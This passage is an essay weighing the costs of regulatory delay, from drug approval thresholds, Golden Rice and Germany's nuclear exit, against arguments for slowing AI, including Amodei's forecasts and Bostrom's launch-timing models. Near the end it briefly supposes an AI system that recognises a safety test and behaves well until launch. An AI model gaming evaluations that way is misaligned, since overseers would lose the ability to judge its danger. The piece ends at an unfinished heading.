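Here α is the threshold, and power is the chance that a working drug passes. H is the harm done by approving a useless drug, and B is the benefit lost by rejecting one that works. The method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with an estimate of how likely the drug is to work, made before anyone sees the trial's result. The three researchers estimated the relative harm of the two errors from American data on how much death and disability each disease causes.

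Suppose there is a new drug for a fatal illness and another for a mild one, and each is as likely to be useless as to work. Approving a useless drug costs 20 lives in either case, because of side effects. Rejecting a working drug costs 200 lives if the illness is fatal, but only 2 if it is mild. With a threshold of 2.5 percent, the trial passes 80 percent of working drugs. With a threshold of 20 percent, the same trial passes 97.5 percent of them. The expected deaths are:

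| Illness | Threshold of 2.5 percent | Threshold of 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.25 + 20 = 20.25 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
| Mild | 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 | 2 + 0.025 = 2.025 |

Each cell shows deaths from approving a useless drug, followed by deaths from rejecting a good one. The lenient threshold is much better for the fatal illness and much worse for the mild one. The best threshold is the one at which a drug that barely passes would do as much expected harm as good. In this example, that is about 28 percent for the fatal illness and 1.3 percent for the mild one.

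Isakov and colleagues reached similar figures from real data. They found that the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, and between 1.2 and 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. Tabarrok cites their work to show that the FDA is far too conservative. The results support him on pancreatic cancer, but also imply that the usual standard is too lenient for prostate cancer.

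The best threshold also depends on the share of candidate drugs that work. If only one in ten candidates for the fatal illness works, the best threshold falls from 28 percent to about 9 percent. A lenient standard could lower that share by attracting worse drugs. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) adds companies' incentives to the analysis and assumes that a drug's final trials cost $50 million. With a threshold of 25 percent, a company could expect to profit from testing a drug it knows is useless if approval were worth more than $200 million. With a threshold of 0.5 percent, approval would have to be worth more than $10 billion.

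The FDA applies different standards to different drugs. For decades it normally asked for two successful trials. If 2.5 percent of useless drugs pass each trial, only 1 in 1,600 passes both. Since 1997 the law has also let the agency accept one trial with supporting evidence, which the paper on incentives represents as a single trial with a threshold of 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that the FDA accepts a higher risk of failure when patients are seriously ill and have no other treatments left. This resembles the advice of Isakov and colleagues, but officials decide case by case, which can make their decisions hard for companies and patients to predict. In 2022 Congress tightened the accelerated route by letting the FDA require a follow-up trial to be under way before it approves a drug.

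### Golden Rice in India

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and makes them more likely to die of infections. Researchers had a prototype by 1999, and opponents of genetically modified crops, including Greenpeace, campaigned against it.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, compared India as it was with an India that had introduced Golden Rice in 2002. They estimated the health benefits using the pessimistic scenario from an earlier study. They found that India lost at least 1.4 million life years over ten years because of the delay, or 2.0 million if a year lost later counts as much as one lost sooner. These figures count healthy years lost to blindness and illness as well as to early death.

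Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated how large a hidden cost the Indian government must have feared for its delay to make sense. They assumed that the government expected to learn in about ten years whether its fears were justified, and that it thought the chances were even. It should then wait only if the feared cost exceeded about 61 percent of the rice's net benefit. The net benefit was about $2.76 billion, so the feared cost had to be at least $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year. They treat this as a measure of the opposition's power, but it can't show that activists caused the delay, because the calculation assumes the rice was available.

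The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover called the claim that Golden Rice was ready in 2002 "silly", according to Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). Stone had said earlier, in the university's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, that the rice had done badly in test plots in the Philippines, where the leading research was taking place, and that its developers had not applied for approval there. Activists destroyed one plot in 2013, but he thought this made little difference because breeders were still struggling to match the yields of the varieties farmers already grew.

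Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be ready in 2002, and that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Each genetic modification needed separate approval, and testing many modified varieties would have cost too much, so developers worked from one modified plant and crossed it into local varieties. This is a fair answer to the charge that they ignored the technical problems, but it doesn't establish that the rice would have been ready in 2002. The study's loss estimate works out to about 204,000 life years per year before discounting. If the rice would have been ready in 2007 without the rules, the total loss is about 1 million life years. If it would have taken until 2012 anyway, regulation caused no loss between 2002 and 2012.

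Golden Rice's effect on health is also uncertain. Stone and Glover questioned whether badly undernourished children can turn its beta-carotene into vitamin A, and how much of the beta-carotene survives months of storage. The Philippines had greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means. Wesseler and Zilberman replied that the deficiency persisted in South Asia, where Golden Rice could be a cheap part of the solution.

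The Philippines is a clearer case of legal obstruction. Its regulators approved commercial growing of a genetically modified rice in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024, citing conflicting scientific views about the risks, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the ruling in December 2025 (Manila Bulletin, 2025). By June 2026 the country had approved a different modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reports that a farmers' network wanted it suspended as well.

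### Closing Germany's nuclear plants

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut down almost half of its nuclear reactors and planned to close the rest by 2022. Unlike the drugs and the rice, these reactors had been working for years, so economists had good records of what people lost.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to compare how Germany produced its electricity with how it would have done so had the reactors kept running. Coal-fired plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The paper estimates the social cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by local air pollution from burning fossil fuels.

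Their 2019 working paper had estimated a higher cost, about $12 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the paper's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which accounted for over 70 percent of that cost. That implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death, so the total depends heavily on how the researchers valued a life. The published estimate was lower, so such estimates can change considerably even when the data are excellent.

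Germany's new wind and solar power could have replaced more coal if the reactors had stayed open, so the fall in coal use over the decade is a weak defense of the phase-out. A better one is that the phase-out may have strengthened public support for renewable energy, in which case Germany would have built less of it if it had kept its reactors. An hourly model of power plants can't test this because it doesn't include public opinion.

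The phase-out reduced the risk of a nuclear accident and the amount of radioactive waste produced. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think these benefits outweighed the deaths from pollution.

### How far the record applies to AI

The German case supports the common accelerationist argument that refusing a technology doesn't make people safe if they use something worse instead. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* applies this argument to AI. If companies stopped building more capable systems today, people would still use the existing ones to spread disinformation and automate jobs, but would miss the gains from better ones. The essay concludes only that both courses carry risks that must be compared, not that faster is safer. For example, a law that keeps a diagnostic system out of a hospital leaves patients with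 doctors who also make mistakes, and a regulator should count those mistakes too.

The work on approval thresholds suggests that a single standard of proof for all AI would be a mistake. A system that finds tumours in patients who would otherwise go undiagnosed should face a lower standard than one that recommends skin cream. This supports faster approval for some medical uses of AI, but much less so faster development of general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

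Losses from delay are easiest to measure when the technology already works. Germany's reactors had run for decades, but Golden Rice was only a prototype in 2000, and 20 years later researchers still disagreed about when farmers could have planted it. The cures that people expect from future AI are at an earlier stage than Golden Rice was then, so estimates of the losses from delaying them are bound to be rougher.

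The harm from mistakenly approving a drug is also limited in ways that harm from AI may not be. A bad drug mainly harms its users and their children, and its maker can withdraw it. Withdrawing thalidomide in Germany took about four years, which was terrible for the affected families, but it limited the total harm. A nuclear accident is closer to what people fear from advanced AI because it harms bystanders. But engineers can estimate the likelihood and damage of a nuclear accident from decades of reactor operation and several well-studied accidents, and no such record exists for superintelligence.

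Suppose a regulator used the trial from the example above to test AI systems, each equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Suppose also that approving a dangerous system would do 10,000 times as much harm as rejecting a safe one. Under the threshold formula, the best threshold would be about 1 in 700,000, and about 97 percent of the safe systems would also fail. Anyone who thinks the harm could be that large, or irreversible, has reason to want a far more informative test before approving anything. An accelerationist who thinks AI is no more dangerous than a drug can keep the ordinary threshold, but past drug delays are not evidence for that belief.

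## How many deaths a slower AI would cost

Andreessen's manifesto claims that any slowing of AI costs lives, but it doesn't estimate how many. The natural starting point is the number of people who die of anything at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts it at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. A day's delay would cost 170,000 lives only if AI were certain to end death from every cause, and would do so a day later for each day that people slowed it down. Anyone who expects less than that needs four numbers:

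expected deaths = yearly deaths × share AI would come to prevent × probability that it does × years of delay in prevention

Suppose AI has a 50% chance of eventually preventing 10% of the world's 62 million annual deaths, and a slowdown delays this by a year. The expected number of additional deaths is 62 million × 0.10 × 0.5 × 1 = 3.1 million, and halving any input halves this number.

| Share prevented | Probability | Delay | Expected deaths |
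|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50 percent | 1 year | 3.1 million |
| 1 percent | 50 percent | 1 year | 310,000 |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 1 year | 15.5 million |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 1 year | 620,000 |
| 10 percent | 50 percent | 1 month | 260,000 |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 1 month | 5,200 |
| 50 percent | 90 percent | 2 years | 55.8 million |

A sceptic could defend 5,200 deaths and an enthusiast 55.8 million, which is more than 10,000 times as many.

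Medicine would come to prevent a tenth of deaths gradually, but the total is the same. Suppose the share rises by half a percentage point a year until it reaches 10 percent after 20 years. A one-year delay then leaves the world half a point behind in each of those years, so about 310,000 more people die each year, or 6.2 million altogether. With an even chance of success, the expected loss is again 3.1 million lives. The total would be smaller if ordinary research found the same cures a few months after AI would have.

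Many of the 62 million are also old, and a woman cured of cancer at 88 may still die of heart failure within a year or two. If each of the 3.1 million would have gained three years, they lose 9.3 million years of life in total. If AI also slowed ageing and each would have gained 30 years, they lose 93 million.

### Amodei's compressed century

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, makes the best-known case for large estimates. Amodei imagines a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields that can work alone for days or weeks and direct laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that once such a system exists, biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

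He reasons that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools that other researchers use, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent limits them, because the same few people make them repeatedly and many came years later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI biologists could pursue many at once and raise the rate tenfold. He doubts they could raise it a hundredfold, because experiments would still have to wait for cells and animals to grow.

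The argument from repeated success is weaker than it looks, because scientists who have made one great discovery also tend to get the money, equipment and best students. But the history of CRISPR suggests that published papers contain other useful connections that nobody has noticed.

Amodei expects AI to make nearly all natural infectious diseases preventable or treatable, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150. He says he didn't use a rigorous method to make this list. His own figures support a smaller claim about cancer. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace, 50 years of progress would cut them by 64 percent and 100 years by 87 percent, while a 95 percent cut would take nearly 150 years. Some of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which better biology doesn't speed up.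 Still, cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so even a 64 percent cut would prevent a tenth of all current deaths.

### Trials, factories and clinics

Amodei asks what would limit progress if intelligence became plentiful, as a shortage of planes limits an air force with plenty of pilots. His answers include a shortage of good data, the time that experiments take, and people's reluctance to change laws and habits. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but considers human, institutional and legal constraints more binding than he does, and so expects slower progress.

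Most of this disagreement concerns clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life. When something works very well, approval comes faster, as with the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which took nine months. He thinks better drugs developed with AI could each be approved in about a year. The statistics partly support him, because the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. A trial of a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients.

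Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well raise that figure. But hospitals must still recruit patients, and doctors must still wait to see what happens to them. Showing that a drug against ageing prolongs life might take decades. Testing safety also requires many patients, however well the drug works. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, doctors can be fairly confident only that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people.

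Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women. Researchers can test drugs for it on a type of rat whose response predicts the human one unusually well. As a result, osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7 percent of phase 3 trials, the large final trials before approval, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. But each trial has to wait for enough patients to break a bone, so it typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drugs still in late-stage development.

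If slower AI delays a drug's design by a year, the drug can reach patients a full year later, even though trials already take years. For example, if testing always takes seven years, a drug designed in 2031 instead of 2030 reaches patients in 2038 instead of 2037. The delay is harmless only if the drug would have spent that year waiting anyway, for instance because companies already had more good candidates than they could afford to test. Osteoporosis seems to be close to this situation. If half the deaths that AI could prevent are from diseases like it, a one-year slowdown delays prevention by only half a year on average, and the estimate of 3.1 million deaths falls to about 1.6 million.

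A shortage of factories or clinics can also keep patients waiting for treatment. Amodei observes that medicines, unlike supersonic aircraft, generally get used once they are developed, but this is truer in rich countries. At the end of 2021, a year after the first approvals of COVID vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, although doctors have known how to cure most cases since the 1950s. Some of the newest treatments are also hard to make in quantity. In CAR-T therapy, which Amodei lists among biology's great advances, technicians usually have to reprogramme each patient's own immune cells. AI might make such treatments cheaper, but discovering more of them would not help patients whose hospitals can't provide the ones that exist.

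Governments could shorten some of these waits without better AI. Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee approves them, without a second review by the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that sites there can start treating patients about twice as fast as in the United States. She also wants regulators to accept more surrogate endpoints. Researchers spent 12 years trying to qualify bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis. A country that paused AI for a year and shortened its trials by a year might lose no time overall. Accelerationists can fairly answer that reforming the trials without pausing AI would be even better.

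### Drugs that AI has helped to design

Rentosertib is the clearest test so far of a drug that owes its existence to AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills patients within three or four years. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify TNIK, a protein involved in the scarring, and to design a molecule that blocks it. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2025) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that the company had a candidate drug about 18 months after it began looking for a target. They then tested its safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

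*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the next trial, a phase 2a study in which 71 patients took either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. The main aim was to check safety. Between 72 and 83 percent of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 percent on the placebo. The trial also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. The average change was +98.4 ml (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) among the 18 patients who took the highest daily amount in a single dose, and −20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) among the 17 on the placebo.

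These intervals overlap. A rough calculation from them puts the difference between the groups between −11 and 248 ml, so the result is encouraging but could still be due to chance. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* also reports that seven patients on that dose had serious adverse events, compared with three on the placebo, and that the quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive.

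Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken the drug in a phase 3 trial, which should treat 320 people for 52 weeks at 47 Chinese centres. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of this phase if all goes well. That is at least twice as long as the company took to find the drug.

Even the time saved in discovery isn't all due to AI. City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026) quotes Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, who estimates that discovery usually takes about four and a half years and that his approach can cut it to between nine and 12 months. But he credits roughly two years of the saving to doing the research in China, which leaves less than half for AI.

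Better odds of success would matter more than faster discovery, since most drugs that enter trials fail. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis which found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. Only 40 percent passed phase 2, which tests for signs that a drug works in patients, and the analysts considered this no better than the rate for ordinary drugs. But the investment-data firm PitchBook sees an improvement because it compares the 40 percent with an industry average of 29 percent, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer figure of 45 percent, also based on limited data.

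PitchBook counted only ten completed trials. Four successes in ten would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, so its projection that AI will raise a drug's overall chance of approval from 8 to 18 percent is mostly speculative. City News Service reports that Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, has said AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials. His statement is more credible because his company would profit from claiming more.

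As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The agency is expected to decide on zasocitinib, the candidate closest to approval, in early 2027. Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and people dispute whether it counts as an AI drug.

This record is a reason to expect little from AI medicine in the next few years. Amodei's forecast, however, was about a "virtual biologist" that would plan experiments, run them and invent new methods, so the record of software that proposes molecules is not much of a test of it.

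### The enzyme system that Claude found

Anthropic gave an early example of such a biologist on 23 September 2026, when it announced that Claude, its general-purpose model, had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, scientists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, and one found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. CRISPR has a similar pattern, and Amodei wrote that he suspected a new gene-editing mechanism.

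Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic has not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal, and some outside experts called it early and incremental. Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he had shared unpublished drafts about them with Claude and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on his work. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that it used his research. Mestre acknowledges that the overlap may be a coincidence.

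If Claude found the system independently, it did in under a day what had taken a specialist far longer, which is some evidence for Amodei's view. But even then, it saved only the time until Mestre's group would have published. Before the discovery could prevent any deaths, researchers would also have to show that the system can edit genes, turn it into a treatment and test the treatment on patients.

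### What only more capable models could provide

Anthropic made this discovery with an existing model, so a pause on training more capable ones would not undo it. Most proposals to slow AI concern the most capable general models. So the deaths to count against such a slowdown are those that only better general models would have prevented.

Rentosertib came from specialised tools. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, is also specialised. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind, is using its own drug-design platform to look for drugs with Eli Lilly and Novartis. A government could restrict general models without restricting any of this work. Companies are also still learning how to use existing general models. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) repeats Anthropic's claim that the drug company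 Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time it spends on clinical study documents from over ten weeks to ten minutes. Even if that is exaggerated, any time Novo Nordisk saved came from using a model from 2025.

Suppose specialised tools and existing models could account for four percentage points of the 10 percent of deaths AI might prevent. A one-year slowdown at the frontier would then cause 62 million × 0.06 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.86 million expected deaths. If queues for trials and clinics again halve the delay, the figure is 930,000. This is less than a third of the original estimate, but more people than malaria kills in a year.

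An accelerationist may object that specialised tools depend on frontier AI for methods and chips, and that a pause would make investors lose interest in both kinds of AI. But a pause might also free chips and engineers for medicine. There is little evidence about which effect would be larger.

Amodei would probably object to the four points. He calls AlphaFold a "narrow tool in a narrow domain" and expects the great gains to come from general systems that do nearly everything a biologist does. If such systems would prevent another 45 percent of deaths, with the same even chance of success and no queues, a year's delay would mean about 14 million more deaths. But they would have to outthink the best scientists and direct laboratories largely on their own. People who want to slow AI worry about these same abilities, so someone who relies on the figure of 14 million can't also dismiss the danger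 by calling AI just another tool.

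## Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that AI could bring enormous gains and dangers. He asks how much risk of extinction people now alive should run in exchange for much longer lives, and how long they should wait for the risk to fall. He takes a person-affecting view, so he leaves out everyone who might be born later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it, since everyone alive today will die of something. He also rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, because a player who puts the gun down is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation may kill him, but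 the disease will kill him if he does nothing, and a successful operation would give him many more years in better health. He might also do well to wait for a better surgeon, if he can live that long.

The comparison makes the decision look more urgent than it is. The heart patient expects to live several more months, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left. The patient also risks only his own life and can refuse the operation. The mathematician Olle Häggström bases his objection about consent on this difference.

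### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the model, humanity either launches superintelligence today or never does. Without it, people live another 40 years on average, roughly the difference between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (just over 30). With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 percent, as it is for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. This chance is the hazard rate, and if it stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by it, or about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

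(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent

For example, with a 90 percent risk that everyone dies at once, people would still expect 140 more years of life on average, instead of 40. But the average is that high only because the other 10 percent of cases would give them such long lives.

Bostrom also gives a general version, in which m0 and m1 are the hazard rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after:

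x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If life after the launch is twice as good as it is now, the limit rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. The length of the extra life matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people lived another 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. Under Bostrom's forum post of the paper, one reader asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got it. The limit would then be about 1 in 80,000. If one person in ten lived for 1,400 years and the rest for 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit 77 percent. If only one in a hundred lived that long, the limit would be 25 percent. The record of tuberculosis treatment shows that equal access isn't a safe assumption.

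### Choosing the date

A government or company might be able to make superintelligence safer by waiting, so Bostrom assumes that the risk falls at a steady rate k while safety research continues. The best launch date is when the harm from waiting slightly longer would equal the benefit.

Suppose the risk has fallen to p. Someone alive at that moment can expect (1 − p)/m1 more years from an immediate launch. Waiting gives her the time itself, and it improves the odds of the launch, which is worth k × p/m1 for each year of waiting. But she may die before the launch, which costs her m0 × (1 − p)/m1 a year. At the best date the gains equal the loss:

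1 + k × p/m1 = m0 × (1 − p)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

The paper's appendix gives the length of the wait instead. If the risk starts at p0, the wait is

t = (1/k) × ln[p0 × (m0 + k) / (m0 − m1)]

After that wait, the remaining risk, p0 × e^(−kt), equals the p above. If the risk is already below p, people should launch at once.

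Take a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The hazard rates are 1/40 = 0.025 and 1/1,400 = 0.0007, and a yearly fall of 10 percent corresponds to k = −ln(0.9) = 0.105. The risk at launch should then be 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 percent. It takes 9.4 years to get there, which agrees with Bostrom's table of waiting times. The same formulas give these results for other cases:

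| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20 percent | Wait if it starts at 50 percent | Wait if it starts at 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10 percent | 18.6 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

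Bostrom prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4, but that is a slip, as one reader noticed.

The longest waits come only when the starting risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate speed. When research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, the work is soon done. If the risk doesn't fall at all, k is zero and the formula gives the 97 percent limit again.

In the worked case, launching at once gives people an average of 700 more years, and waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910. Waiting 20 years gives them about 813 and cuts the risk to 6 percent. Any wait of up to about 28 years is better than an immediate launch. So even on these assumptions, people lose more years if the launch is nine years too early than if it is ten years too late.

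Assuming a gain larger than 1,400 years has little effect on the launch date. If a successful launch made people immortal, they should launch when the risk is 19.2 percent instead of 18.6 percent. But a much smaller gain does change the date. If people would live only another 60 years after a successful launch, they should wait 19.5 years, until the risk is 6.4 percent.

### How many people die during the wait

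Assuming a constant hazard rate favours an early launch. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, or about 200 million. The real number is about 62 million, or roughly 0.75 percent, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. In the model, 21 percent of people now alive would therefore die during the 9.4-year wait, while the true figure would be 7 or 8 percent.

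The formula still works if m0 is the death rate, at the time of launch, among people alive today. That rate will rise as they age. If it is about 1 percent by then, the best time to launch is in about 17 years, when the risk is 8 percent. Correcting the death rate nearly doubles the wait in the worked case, even though the value of long life and the speed of safety research stay the same.

By the same formula, the heart patient with six months to live has a hazard rate of 2 per year and should accept a launch at a risk of up to 95 percent, far more than the average person should accept.

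### Discounting and better lives

Bostrom then allows for people caring less about years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life 23 years from now is worth half as much as one today. The formula's denominator now includes this rate along with m0 and k, so in the worked case the risk at launch falls to 15 percent and the wait grows to 11.3 years.

Discounting has a much bigger effect on the choice between now and never. At 3 percent, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 expected years about as much as 18. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 18/33, or about 44 percent with unrounded figures. The limit of 97 percent therefore depends on caring as much about one's thousandth year as about the next one. Some philosophers think a rational person would care equally about both, but many people don't.

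Waiting is less attractive if life after the launch would also be better. With the same discount rate, the wait in the worked case falls from 11.3 years to 6.7 if life would be twice as good, 4.1 if ten times as good, and 3.6 if infinitely good. Even in that last case it makes sense to let the risk fall first, because people mainly want to reach the new world alive.

A higher discount rate can also shorten the wait. If life after the launch is twice as good, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 percent cuts the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person dislikes putting off the better life.

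### A coin flip for twice the life

Few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubled their remaining life and tails killed them at once. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before. The value of a life with x discounted, quality-adjusted years becomes proportional to

x^(1 − γ)

If γ is zero, every year counts equally, and a higher γ makes people more cautious. Bostrom uses 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. With a 3 percent discount rate and a life twice as good, the wait in the worked case rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 25 to 21 percent.

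A γ of 0.26 is still not very cautious. Someone with that value would refuse the coin flip but accept it if heads came up 60 percent of the time, even with a 40 percent chance of immediate death. Many people would surely refuse that too. Bostrom also tries 0.35, which lengthens the wait to 9 years. No one has lived for centuries, though, so surveys can't establish how much people would value such a life once they had it.

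### Reaching the capability fast, then pausing

In the models so far, safety research proceeds at a constant pace. Bostrom expects it to go faster once researchers have the finished system. Until then, they can study only weaker systems and don't know exactly what they will have to make safe. Afterward, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the research. Progress will slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

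In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, and 25 percent a year for the next 12. It then falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year after that. A risk of 50 percent would drop to about 26 percent in the first 1.3 years. At 5 percent a year, another five years would bring it down only to 20 percent. For this reason, the best pause in the model is often 1.3 years. It is generally longer when the starting risk is very high, and reaches 6.3 years in some scenarios.

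If research goes best with the finished system, it may be better to build that system sooner. Suppose it would normally take five years to build, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year during that time. In the model, the best strategy is then to build it at once if possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than planned. Bostrom summarizes this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

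The strategy depends on the pause taking place. On the simple measure of life expectancy, without discounting, it gives these results for that example:

| | With a pause of 1.3 years | With no pause |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system at once | 1,002 years | 700 years |
| Build it in five years | 960 years | 762 years |

Hurrying gains 42 years if the pause follows and loses 62 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a pause is above about 60 percent. That assumes hurrying doesn't make a pause less likely, but it could easily do so, because a company that has raced to the front may have rivals a few months behind. Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months. He also lists many ways pauses can go wrong, and says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

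Only the first half of this advice supports accelerationism. Andreessen's claim that any deceleration leads to deaths would be an argument against the pause before launch, but in most of these scenarios that pause saves more expected life than it loses.

### Letting tests decide

In the models so far, the person choosing the date knows how dangerous the system is. In a further model, the person does not know, and Bostrom assigns equal probability to an initial risk of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails the test 30 percent of the time.

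Before any test, the average risk is 50 percent. If researchers could test the system immediately, a pass would lower the average to about 20 percent and a failure would raise it to about 80 percent. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, rather than on a fixed date.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the wait. In one scenario they lengthen the average pause from 3.9 years to 5.1 and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9 percent to 20.6. In another they shorten the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk rises from 15.4 percent to 16.9, because people no longer wait as long to launch systems that are probably safe. Both changes improve the outcome by the model's measure, but only by about 3 percent.

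The model assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. A system that recognized the test and behaved well until launch would pass no matter how dangerous it was, and each pass would make people more confident without good reason. Bostrom also stresses that the developer must be willing to act on a failure.

### Who gains from an early launch

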